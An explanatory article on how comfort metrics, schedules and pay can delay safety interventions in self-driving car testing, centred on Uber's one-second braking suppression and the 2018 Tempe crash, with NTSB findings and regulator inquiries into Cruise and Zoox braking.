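# How incentives for smooth driving can suppress safety interventions in autonomous-vehicle testing

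## Why smooth driving and safety interventions compete

Companies test self-driving cars on public roads, usually with an employee aboard, to find failures before the cars carry passengers on their own. To keep a failure from becoming a crash, the software can brake hard or swerve, or the employee can take control. These interventions make the ride less smooth, interrupt the long runs that companies like to report, and can each require hours of review. Companies therefore have reasons to want fewer interventions, and those reasons apply even when an intervention would prevent a collision. The problem drew wide attention after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Uber had built a one-second delay into the software's emergency braking.

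### How a road test works

The automated driving system, the software and sensors that drive the car without human control, repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) scan the surroundings, and the software combines their readings to identify and track objects. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (2026) explains that the system then has to work out whether any object poses a collision risk, and whether to brake (and how hard) or steer clear, given the car's speed, the movement of other traffic and the grip of the road. To brake, the system sends a command to the electronic brakes without anyone touching a pedal. Engineers usually divide this work into perception (what is there), prediction (where it will go) and planning (what the car should do). A mistake at any stage can make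 the car brake unnecessarily or fail to brake when it should.

Robotaxi developers are mostly aiming for Level 4 automation. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes a Level 4 system as one that handles all driving, monitoring and safety-critical functions without human help, but only within set areas or conditions. During testing nobody yet knows whether the system can do that, so a safety driver, also called a vehicle operator or test specialist, sits behind the wheel, watches the road and takes control when needed. The job is harder than it sounds because nothing happens for long stretches. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a review of crash reports, describes a safety driver for the shuttle company May Mobility who fell asleep in Atlanta in January 2026 with one hand on the steering wheel. The hand kept the car from steering,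 and the car hit a fire hydrant.

The terms intervention, takeover and disengagement overlap. An intervention is any action that interrupts normal driving to avoid harm, whether the software brakes hard or the safety driver steps in. A takeover is an intervention in which the safety driver brakes, steers or accelerates. A disengagement is any switch from automated to manual driving, whether the person or the system starts it. California required companies to count certain kinds of disengagement. Switching to manual at the end of a test route is a disengagement even if nothing went wrong. A car that brakes hard for a pedestrian and then continues in automated mode has intervened without a disengagement.

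The people who judge test results look at different evidence. Engineers replay recordings of single events to find the fault. Managers compare software versions using totals, such as miles driven, takeovers, or hard brakes per trip. Investors mostly get demonstration rides and headline figures. Regulators receive crash reports, which US companies must file under a 2021 federal order, and can demand more data when they suspect a defect. The totals that everyone else relies on don't show whether the car was right to brake, and usually only engineers examine single events closely enough to tell.

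### What a hard brake measures

Deceleration is the rate at which a car loses speed, measured in metres per second squared (m/s²). A car travelling at 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and braking gently at 3 m/s² stops in about 30 metres. If it brakes at 8 m/s², which is near the limit for ordinary tyres on a dry road, it stops in about 11 metres, which is 19 metres shorter.

Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, in metres per second cubed, and passengers feel it as a jolt. They can brace fairly well against a steady push, but a sudden one reaches them before they can react. If the brakes take 0.8 seconds to build up to 8 m/s², the jerk is 10 m/s³; if they take 0.2 seconds, it is 40 m/s³. The slower build-up feels much better, but it adds nearly 4 metres to the stopping distance from 30 mph. A cap on jerk therefore makes the car take longer to stop, which matters only in emergencies.

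A comfort metric measures how a ride feels, such as by counting hard brakes or jolts per trip. Its weakness is that the same physical event can be good driving, bad driving or a late rescue. Zoox, the robotaxi company owned by Amazon, has described all three in its filings. In a California crash report, Zoox wrote that its car "appropriately braked hard" when a cyclist on an e-bike veered across its path in San Francisco. In a 2025 recall, the company conceded that its software may have "braked unnecessarily hard" in certain circumstances. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes an empty car that drove into a fire scene hidden by smoke on 20 June 2026 and only then braked hard while trying to steer away. Braking was right in that case, but it was also evidence that something had gone wrong several seconds earlier.

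A count per trip treats all of these equally. It also includes the case in which a driverless Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. Understanding AI reports that, according to Waymo, the car had braked from 17 mph to 6 mph. Crash energy rises with the square of speed, so the impact carried about an eighth of the energy it would have had without the braking. It is fair to ask whether the car should have been going slower that close to a school at drop-off time, and both the NTSB and the US vehicle-safety regulator opened investigations. But braking more gently in the last second would have made the impact worse.

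A driver who sees a hazard early can brake both safely and smoothly. Comfort and safety conflict when the hazard is sudden, or when the evidence for it is poor and waiting for better evidence leaves too little distance to brake gently.

### When to react to a possible hazard

Neither the software nor the safety driver can be certain that a hazard is real. A shape at the kerb could be a crouching child or a bin bag. Let p be the chance that the hazard is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, that is, of reacting to nothing, and L the cost of missing a real hazard. Reacting costs F only if the hazard turns out not to exist, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Reacting is the better choice when pL is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to:

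**p > F / (F + L)**

Suppose a needless hard brake carries a penalty of 1 and a missed hazard a penalty of 999. The threshold is then 1/1,000, so a car that follows the rule brakes for anything with more than a 0.1% chance of being a real hazard. At the threshold, this means accepting 999 false alarms for each real hazard.

Now suppose a company target makes each false alarm count ten times as much, and the person deciding feels only a tenth of the harm from a crash because most of it falls on others.

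| What the decision-maker feels | F | L | Threshold for reacting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full costs | 1 | 999 | 0.1% |
| False alarms count tenfold | 10 | 999 | about 1% |
| Only a tenth of the crash cost | 1 | 99.9 | about 1% |
| Both | 10 | 99.9 | about 9% |

Either change alone raises the threshold to about 1%. Together they raise it to about 9%, because the threshold depends on the ratio of F to L and the two distortions multiply. The car or driver now ignores hazards ninety times as likely as those that used to justify a reaction, though no one in this example decided to tolerate crashes. One person set a target for ride quality, and another is a little insulated from the consequences.

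If 1,000 moments each carry a 2% chance of a real hazard, 20 will involve one on average. Braking every time produces 980 false alarms, which do 980 units of harm. Never braking produces 20 missed hazards, which do 19,980 units of harm, about twenty times as much. But a decision-maker using the distorted weights counts the false alarms as 9,800 units and the misses as 1,998, so braking every time seems nearly five times as harmful as never braking.

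The rule is a simplification. It assumes that reacting always prevents the harm, but Zoox described contact with the e-bike as unavoidable even though the car braked. If a reaction removes only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes F/(F + eL), which is somewhat higher. The rule also treats the choice as all or nothing, when a car can slow a little at first and brake harder as the evidence gets stronger. The numbers are invented, and there is no agreed way to weigh a jolt against a death. Even so, anything that makes F seem larger or L seem smaller to the person deciding raises the certainty they will want before acting.

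Evidence about a hazard usually improves as the car gets closer, so a car that needs more certainty before it reacts will react later. At 30 mph, the car travels more than 13 metres during a one-second delay, which is more than the 11 metres it needs for a hard stop.

### Three ways an organisation changes the costs

An organisation can shift F and L through pay, the schedule and comfort metrics. The decision rule describes how each would work, but determining whether a particular company's incentives had this effect requires evidence about that company.

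Pay acts most directly on the safety driver. If a bonus depends on uninterrupted miles, or if supervisors mark drivers down for needless takeovers, a driver loses money or standing after a false alarm, and F goes up. The driver doesn't have to calculate this, because remembering the awkward conversation after the last needless takeover is enough. L is more complicated because it depends on who is at risk. In a collision with a lorry, the safety driver could be seriously hurt, and no bonus scheme is likely to outweigh that. But in a collision with a pedestrian, the driver will probably escape serious injury, and most of the harm falls on a stranger. The incentive to wait is therefore likely to do the most damage when the person at risk is outside the car.

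Deadlines put pressure on managers and engineers. Each false alarm that interrupts a test, or sends a software version back for more changes, uses up days the team cannot spare before launch. A missed hazard is only a possibility, and it may come after the launch, when another team is responsible. Safety researchers use the term production pressure for output, cost or schedule goals that compete with safe working. This pressure can raise F and lower L at the same time (the bottom row of the table).

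Comfort metrics can affect the software itself. Engineers who must reduce the number of hard brakes per trip can do so either by improving the sensors and predictions, which reduces false alarms, or by raising the threshold for hard braking, which is quicker.

A metric that counts every hard brake, needed or not, creates a further problem. The decision-maker incurs a penalty, m, for reacting even when the hazard is real, so the rule becomes p > (F + m)/(F + L). With F at 1, m at 9 and L at the reduced 99.9, the threshold is about 10%, a little worse than before. Unlike the original threshold, this one can also exceed 100%. That happens if m is larger than the part of L that the decision-maker feels, and then no hazard is certain enough to justify braking. It's hard to believe that any engineer or driver would follow the rule to that extreme, but the case shows why a penalty for false alarms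 is much less dangerous than a penalty for hard brakes.

Relying on the driving log also biases managers toward smooth driving. The log records every hard brake, whether it saved a life or startled a passenger, but it may not record a hazard that the car ignored without consequence. Managers who rely on it will therefore see the downsides of reacting every day, but very rarely those of failing to react.

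### When a smoother ride is a safer one

F can involve injuries as well as discomfort, so the people who set comfort targets have a safety reason for doing so. On 20 February 2020, a driverless EasyMile shuttle carrying two passengers and a safety operator through Columbus, Ohio, stopped abruptly from 7.1 mph. *EasyMile autonomous shuttles barred from carrying passengers* (Duncan, 2020) describes onboard footage in which the stop throws the operator off his feet in mid-sentence. A 44-year-old passenger came off her seat and went to hospital with minor injuries. A sudden stop can be dangerous even at this speed, since stopping from 7 mph in half a second, for example, takes an average deceleration of more than 6 m/s².

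Five days later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle-safety regulator, suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in 10 states. Insurance Journal (2020) reported EasyMile's reply that the shuttle had "made an emergency stop as it is programmed to do for safety", so a safety action had hurt someone. Smart Columbus (2020), the city programme behind the service, traced the stop to a slight deviation in the steering and said that adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them. Smart Cities Dive lists the remedies as seat belts, signs and audio messages about sudden stops, and training for operators to remind passengers to hold on. These measures lower F in the rule, because a belted passenger suffers less from a false alarm, and they don't make the shuttle slower to react.

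Test drivers have fared worse. SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (2026) cites a September 2026 TechCrunch review of workplace-injury data, which found at least 24 injuries from sudden braking and swerving among people testing cars for Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025. Transdev, the contractor that employs testers for Waymo, reported 11 injuries in 2025, mostly from aggressive braking. BGR mentions a driver in Phoenix who could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event. Zoox drivers described abrupt braking for road debris that did not exist. Zoox called the injuries minimal given the millions of miles its fleet had driven, and added that hard braking is sometimes necessary. One of the Waymo cases supports that last point. SlashGear reports that a car braked so hard for children in its path that the test driver missed 175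 days of work.

These injuries also show that an organisation can set F too low. If a contractor's employee gets whiplash, the company that writes the software may be little affected.

Hard braking also puts people behind the car at risk. NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, on 12 December 2022, after three reports of crashes in which a Cruise car braked hard and a road user approaching fast from behind ran into it. All three cars had a safety driver. By the time it closed the inquiry on 20 August 2024, NHTSA (2024) had analysed 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to 10 crashes. Four of these injured a vulnerable road user, a category that includes cyclists and pedestrians. The agency selected the events using thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking", so the total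 doesn't measure how many were false alarms.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), filed on 9 August for all 1,194 cars in its US fleet, gives three possible causes of unexpected braking: the software could mispredict the path of someone following closely, the sensors could lose precision at very short range, or the software could react wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. Cruise did not accept that it had a defect to recall. It had shown the regulator data indicating that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers, and it wrote that it was filing the recall to close the matter.

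The Zoox inquiry ran from 10 May 2024 to 31 March 2025 and followed a similar course on a smaller scale. Two motorcycles had hit the back of Zoox test cars within five days, both with safety drivers aboard. In Las Vegas on 24 April, the car braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist alongside it while a motorcyclist was accelerating, apparently to overtake. In San Francisco on 28 April, the software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcycle that was riding between lanes. NHTSA (2025) found that Zoox's cars had contributed to four collisions in all, three of them with injuries, and Zoox recalled the software on 258 vehicles. Zoox says in its chronology that it took interim measures within a day of each crash and had updated both its fleets by November 2024. It also says it told the regulator that, in its preliminary view, such cases were too mild and rare for either problem to be a defect.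 However, SlashGear reports that Zoox test drivers told TechCrunch their cars were still braking too hard as of July 2026.

In both inquiries, the regulator cited company data on hard braking after the software updates as one reason to close the case. Cruise's data showed fewer incidents, and Zoox's showed that the problem had been resolved. Using this data is reasonable, but as with any comfort metric, a higher threshold for braking would also lower the number. Cruise attributed its improvement to better perception, prediction and planning, which would be a good way to reduce hard braking, but the lower number isn't enough to confirm that explanation.

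Not every rear-end crash results from the front car's braking. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, over what was probably more than 100 million miles. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, but in 24 of those the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or a red light. Only a couple looked like possible cases of unnecessary braking. When Waymo's cars did err, they were nearly always too cautious, such as by stopping in a bad place or staying there too long.

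The opposite error also occurs. On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 200 cars running software from Avride, another developer, for changing lanes into other vehicles and failing to avoid objects in the road. The opening document lists 16 crashes and one injury, while Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026) gives the number of incidents the agency cited as 21. According to the recall, the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence".

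The Cruise figures allow a rough estimate of how far the danger of hard braking should move the threshold. Ten crashes in 7,632 hard brakes is about one in 760. If we assume, pessimistically, that each such crash is as bad as missing a real hazard, at 999 units, then every hard brake carries an expected crash harm of about 1.3 units on top of the 1 unit for the jolt. This raises F to 2.3 and the threshold from 0.1% to about 0.23%, a large enough change that a company that ignored it would be hurting people needlessly. The right figure would be higher where a motorcycle is close behind or passengers are standing, but it is nowhere near 9%. The estimate relies on one company's fleet and on made-up units, and it leaves out injuries inside the car, so it could be off by a good deal. However, it would have to be off by a factor of about forty before concern for people's safety could justify the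 threshold that the distorted incentives produced.

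## Uber's smooth-ride target and its one-second braking delay

A year before one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, Uber was already tracking how often the cars made the people inside uncomfortable. IBTimes UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention* describes three measures Uber tracked. The first was the average distance between interventions by the safety driver. The second counted only "critical" interventions, which prevented harm or damage. The third was the distance between "bad experiences", such as harsh braking, that were uncomfortable but not dangerous.

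*Uber Sharply Lags Competition in Self-Driving Progress* (Morris, 2017) reported, citing documents leaked to the technology site Recode, that Uber's safety drivers took over once every 0.8 miles in the week ending 8 March 2017, slightly more often than in late January. Between January and early March, the distance between bad experiences fell from more than four miles to less than two.

Anand's *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help* gives the Arizona figures by route for the week of 5 March. On Scottsdale Road, a straight 24-mile stretch, the cars averaged 0.67 miles between interventions and 2 miles between bad experiences, so an end-to-end trip would have included about a dozen jolts or scares. On a loop at Arizona State University, the averages were 1.3 and 7 miles. A single week of data proves little, and Uber said its figures could include routine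 handovers near the end of a trip.

Uber's definition of a bad experience included braking too hard, jerking forcefully and anything else the car did that might startle passengers. Like other comfort metrics, it did not depend on whether the car was right to brake.

### The chief executive's ride

Dara Khosrowshahi became Uber's chief executive in August 2017 and considered closing the self-driving unit. He decided to keep it and planned to take a test ride in April 2018, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking*. Employees were anxious to make a good impression, and the cars were having trouble reaching an internal goal of 13 miles per intervention. People inside the company called the ride "Dara's ride" or "Dara's run", according to Matousek and Bort's *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange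 term*.

Brad Templeton's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* (2018), a commentary on a longer Business Insider investigation, reports that the team was ordered to make the ride smoother before the demonstration, with no more than one incident per demo. An incident meant a mistake by the car, such as braking for a nonexistent obstacle or stopping because its software couldn't determine what to do. A reader's summary of the same investigation, in Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, mentions a "big year-end demonstration" instead of an April ride. Uber may have planned two events or moved one.

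The 2017 figures suggest how demanding this target was. At the better of the two Arizona averages, 7 miles per bad experience, a ten-mile demonstration ride would include an average of 1.4 bad experiences. If they occur at random, about four rides in ten would include more than one. To reduce that to one ride in twenty, the car would need to average about 28 miles between bad experiences, four times as far. The software had probably improved by the end of 2017, but a team that was still missing its goal for interventions had no obvious way to make the ride several times smoother in a few months.

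Uber could quickly make the ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things, which Templeton compares to turning down a dial. He thinks a smooth ride is worth pursuing in the long run, since customers won't put up with a car that keeps braking abruptly, but only after the developer has made sure that it won't significantly compromise safety.

Uber stopped carrying passengers in its test cars in November 2017 to concentrate on development, according to the NTSB's official report on the crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). For the last four months before the crash, comfort therefore had little to do with customers. On an ordinary test run, hard braking could hurt or annoy only Uber's own employees and drivers behind them.

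### How action suppression worked

Uber's software normally adjusted speed and steering gradually. It treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take a deceleration of more than 7 m/s² or a jerk of more than 5 m/s³. The NTSB sets out what followed:

1. The software held back its braking for one second. Uber called this action suppression.
2. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The safety driver could also take over, but the car gave no alert that anything was wrong.
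3. If the danger remained after the second was up, the software worked out whether it could still avoid the collision within the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³. If it could, it braked as hard as those limits allowed.
4. If it could not, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. It did not brake fully just to make the impact less severe.

The jerk limit affected this procedure more than the deceleration limit did. When a car travelling at 45 mph brakes for a stationary object, a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ means that its deceleration takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². The car covers about 26 metres in that time and needs about 42 metres in total to stop. It would need only about 29 metres if it could brake at 7 m/s² from the start. So for any object between 29 and 42 metres away, the software declared an emergency and held back the brakes only because the jerk limit prevented it from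 applying them quickly.

The order of the steps was also a problem. The software declared an emergency when it was already too late to stop within the limits, and a one-second delay at 45 mph brought the car 20 metres closer. The third step could therefore help only if the hazard had moved or the software had changed its estimate of where the hazard was going. If a real obstacle stayed in the lane and the driver did nothing, the procedure always led to the fourth step.

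This left the safety driver as the main protection in an emergency. But the NTSB notes that Uber expected the driver to intervene only when a collision was imminent, and not because the software had misclassified something. The driver, like the software, was supposed to wait until nearly certain before acting. Templeton, by contrast, assumed that safety drivers are told to intervene at any sign of risk.

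The silence during the first second is hard to justify even if false alarms were frequent. A needless beep does far less harm than a needless hard brake, so under the decision rule the car should beep at a much lower certainty than it brakes. In the comments under his post, Templeton writes that he can hardly think of a reason not to alert the driver to a probable obstacle. One possible reason is that drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often, but the NTSB does not record Uber giving that explanation.

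### The last 5.6 seconds

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue, where there was no crosswalk. Street lights lit the road, and the speed limit was 45 mph. The car's radar picked her up when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. This is how the software interpreted her from then on, according to the NTSB:

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path |
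|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Standing still or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane to the left |
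| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Herzberg was walking steadily from left to right. The software missed this because it discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified her from "vehicle" to "unknown" or "bicycle", it treated her as a new object with no past movement and fell back on a default. It assumed that an unknown object was standing still and that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, so under either assumption it could not predict that she would cross the road.

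The design also made no allowance for jaywalking. According to the final accident report's analysis, the software could identify a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it would not assume that the person meant to cross. It could predict a crossing only from observed movement, which required its classification of the person to stay the same. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* made the broader claim that the software couldn't classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. Uber knew that people crossed mid-block. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and it trained its safety drivers to expect jaywalkers.

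At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was fully in the car's path, so that plan no longer worked, and action suppression began. The car was slowing slightly, but only because it was preparing for a right turn at the next junction. At 0.2 seconds the suppression ended, the alert sounded and the software began slowing the car gradually. The safety driver, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

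Perception and prediction failures used up the first 4.4 of the 5.6 seconds, and no braking rule would have made up for them. When Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the car recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross. At that distance, the car could have stopped before reaching Herzberg with a steady deceleration of about 2.3 m/s², which a passenger would hardly notice.

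Uber compensated for weak perception by delaying the car's response to sudden detections. But a system with weak perception also detects real people suddenly, because it did not recognize them earlier. Action suppression therefore delayed braking in the situations where the system was most likely to have failed to recognize someone.

### What braking at once would have done

In the last 1.2 seconds before impact, the car slowed from 43.2 mph to 40.5 mph over one second and then to 39 mph when it hit. These recorded speeds imply that it travelled about 22 metres in that time, nearly 19 of them during the one-second wait that the braking rules imposed.

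The table estimates what would have happened if the car had started braking as soon as the software recognised the emergency. The estimates ignore brake lag, the short delay before the brakes respond to a command. Uber adopted the 20 m/s³ limit after the crash, when it also gave up action suppression. The last row uses 9 m/s², the average deceleration that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that stretch of road.

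| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Impact speed | Crash energy compared with the real crash |
|---|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph (recorded) | 100% |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | about 35 mph | about 80% |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | about 23 mph | about 35% |
| 9 m/s² at once | stops about 1.5 metres short | none |

A brake lag of 0.2 seconds would raise the 35 mph figure to nearly 38 mph and the 23 mph figure to about 28 mph, and the car in the last row would no longer stop in time. The original estimates also leave out the car's gentle slowing for the turn. Starting from that deceleration instead of from zero would lower them to about 30 mph and 22 mph. A slower car also arrives later, which gives the pedestrian more time to get out of the way, but in the 23 mph case she would have gained only about a quarter of a second, enough to walk a third of a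 metre. She would probably still have been hit, though much less hard.

Removing the one-second wait alone would have changed little. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software would have immediately checked whether it could avoid the collision within its limits. It couldn't, so it would have sounded the alert and slowed gradually. The alert would have come a second earlier, but the driver looked up about a second before the impact anyway, and the NTSB concluded that by then she could not avoid the crash.

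Removing only the rule against braking to soften an impact would have reduced the impact speed even less. After the one-second delay, the car was 3.5 metres from Herzberg. Even with the later jerk limit, braking over that distance would have slowed the car by less than 1 mph. Uber would have had to drop both rules to reduce the impact speed to 35 mph, and raise the jerk limit as well to reduce it to 23 mph.

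The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking "may be reasonable from a technical perspective", since a developmental system is bound to produce false alarms, but its formal finding criticises the refusal to brake when a crash was unavoidable. That refusal is harder to defend in principle, because the car had already spent a second checking the hazard. But in this crash, the car used up during that second the distance it needed for any later braking, so the NTSB was arguably too lenient about the delay.

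### Volvo's emergency brake

The test car was a Volvo XC90 with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Journalists who report that Uber turned off emergency braking do not always specify whether they mean Volvo's system or Uber's, but the two decisions had different explanations.

Uber and Volvo both told the NTSB that their systems were incompatible. Their radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize one system's command over the other's if both were sent at once. Neither company mentioned ride quality. The conflict was real but solvable. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars, worked out with Volvo which system should have priority, and kept Volvo's braking on during tests.

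Volvo ran a simulation to see what its system would have done in Tempe. It simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movement, varying her walking speed and crossing angle, and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. The simulated system recognised from 50 metres away that she was on a collision course. It warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. When the driver did not react, the car avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions by slowing enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

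A manufacturer's simulation of its own product, assuming perfect sensors, is not strong evidence by itself. Volvo's pedestrian braking also covered speeds only up to 43 mph, and the car had been doing nearly 45 mph until shortly before the crash. But independent tests support the simulation's result. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, tested the same model and year of car on a closed course at the speed of the Tempe crash, with a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly before hitting it. Euro NCAP, the European crash-testing programme, had tested another Volvo with the same generation of technology, which avoided a crossing adult at speeds up to 37 mph.

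These results are relevant to action suppression because the Volvo system was already on sale in ordinary cars. Drivers would not accept a car that braked hard every few miles, so the system's false-alarm rate must have been tolerable. The NTSB pointed out that Uber had replaced this system with one that was, in some respects, worse at avoiding collisions.

### The ride or the false alarms

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced action suppression because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. Matousek and Bort, citing employees and internal documents, report that the unit turned off emergency braking partly to impress Khosrowshahi.

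There is good evidence that false alarms were a serious problem. Business Insider's *Uber employees describe a stressful and 'ridiculous' culture* gives the account of Ryan Kelley, a safety driver in Pittsburgh who spent three hours in December 2017 in a car that braked hard and needlessly for anyone walking on the pavement. His head kept hitting the headrest, and he developed a pounding headache and tunnel vision. Uber fired Kelley the following month over a stop sign, so he has a reason to be angry with the company, but Uber's response supports his account of the braking. The manager responsible for safety went out in the car, felt the braking and took drivers off the route until engineers had fixed the problem. Any limits on hard braking that were in force by then had not prevented this.

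Uber also had reason to worry about traffic behind its cars. The NTSB counted 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. The report does not say how many of these followed a hard brake. If many did, Uber had a safety argument for braking less abruptly, and Business Insider reports that the engineers cited safety reasons when they disabled hard braking. Templeton suggests a better way to handle this risk, which is to let the braking threshold depend on traffic, so that a car with nobody close behind can brake even for obstacles that may not be real. Uber's triggers, as the NTSB describes them, did not account for what was behind the car.

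Templeton also questions whether "disabled" is the right word. He compares Uber's system to an early radar that detects stopped cars but also reacts to every bridge and overhead sign. A car with such a radar would brake hard at each bridge, so its makers would leave the function off, and he doubts that leaving it off counts as disabling emergency braking. In light of the leaks, he allows that Uber may have had a usable level of emergency braking and turned it down because it spoiled the demos, but he still doubts that it was simply on or off.

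The accident report supports him on that last point. The software could still brake at 7 m/s², which is hard by any ordinary standard, as long as the deceleration built up slowly enough and the braking would prevent the collision. Business Insider therefore overstated the restriction when it wrote that engineers had "completely disabled" the car's ability to brake hard. The restriction was still severe, and in Tempe it had the same effect as having no emergency brake.

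The credibility of the story about the ride depends mostly on Business Insider's sources. Its article *'We have screwed up'* says that they were half a dozen people who all worked at Uber on the day of the crash, and that its reporters checked their accounts against emails, internal documents and police reports. It also says Business Insider showed Uber the findings before publication. At a staff meeting the following week, Eric Meyhofer, the head of the self-driving unit, called the coverage sensational and implied that it came from former employees. Khosrowshahi also criticised the publication, but conceded that "we have screwed up". Neither of them addressed the claim about braking or the ride in his answer.

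The NTSB's factual account, analysis and findings do not mention a smooth-ride target or any instruction about how the car should feel. They give Uber's explanation that the braking delay was meant to guard against false alarms, and they attribute the company's failings to weak risk assessment, poor supervision of its drivers and an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB named the probable cause as the driver's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It did not rule out a link between the smooth-ride target and the braking rules, but the evidence for that link comes only from press reporting.

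The two explanations also overlap. Braking for an object that wasn't there was the sort of incident that the demonstration target limited, so an engineer who wanted fewer false alarms and a manager who wanted a smooth ride would have asked for the same change. The insiders claim only that the demonstration ride was part of the motive. Most likely, the false alarms were a real problem, and the demonstration made it more urgent to get rid of them by whatever method was quickest. The evidence does not establish that Uber's cars would have braked sooner without the demonstration.

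Neither motive fully explains why Uber's software would not brake hard when a crash was unavoidable. Uber allowed hard braking only if the software calculated that it could avoid the collision, but braking hard for a false alarm is equally unpleasant either way. Objects that appeared suddenly at close range may have been false detections more often, but the NTSB does not record Uber making that argument.

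If the chief executive's ride did influence the design, the resulting risk extended to ordinary test drives, because the whole Volvo test fleet was running the same software at the time of the crash. Templeton assumes that team leaders would have acted as safety drivers on that ride, ready to brake for anything the software ignored, and he argues that a team with such drivers could get away with tuning the car for smoothness. But Uber had cut the crew from two people to one, so on ordinary nights in Tempe a single employee had to make up for the braking that the software held back.

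## Uber's safety drivers: mileage pressure, rewards and supervision

Uber had 254 safety drivers in Tempe for 40 test cars. The NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes ten teams whose shifts together covered 5 am to 3:30 am the next day. The driver in the fatal crash worked from 4 pm to 2:30 am, four days a week. Wired's *'I'm the Operator'* (2022), which draws on interviews with her and her colleagues, puts the pay at about $20 to $24 an hour with full benefits. Many of the drivers had come from cleaning crews, delivery work or ordinary Uber driving, so they had a lot to lose by falling out with a supervisor.

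The rules required drivers to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake. They had to watch both the road and the software's behaviour, take control in an emergency, and tag unusual events on a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. These events included things outside the car (such as a stopped school bus), odd actions by the car and equipment faults. After a takeover, the tablet showed two icons for ten seconds, and Uber told drivers to press one if possible: "Critical" if the situation had been potentially hazardous, "Autonomy" if it had not. The NTSB points out that using the tablet meant occasionally looking away from the road. Just after a takeover is a bad time to look away, and a car at 45 mph travels 200 metres while the icons are showing.

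According to the NTSB's preliminary report of May 2018, drivers also had to monitor diagnostic messages on the screen. Phoenix New Times' *NTSB Report Suggests Uber's Backup Driver More at Fault Than Car* quotes an Uber spokesperson who disagreed, saying that drivers were "not required to do anything with the diagnostics" and that their focus was the road ahead.

### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people. Ideally, the driver called out obstacles and signs, and the person in the passenger seat checked on a laptop that the software had detected them. This routine gave the driver a constant reason to look at the road. During September and October, Uber combined the two jobs. The driver in the Tempe crash, who had begun training for the passenger seat, switched to working alone on 25 October.

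Uber told the NTSB that it moved from two people per car to one because the new tablet made tagging simple enough for one person and because the change let it run more cars. It told CityLab, which interviewed two former drivers soon after the crash, that staff could annotate interventions from the car's logs after a shift, and that the passenger had never been responsible for safety. But the NTSB's operations report lists wider duties for the passenger, including identifying abnormal driving and calling out road signs, both of which require watching the road.

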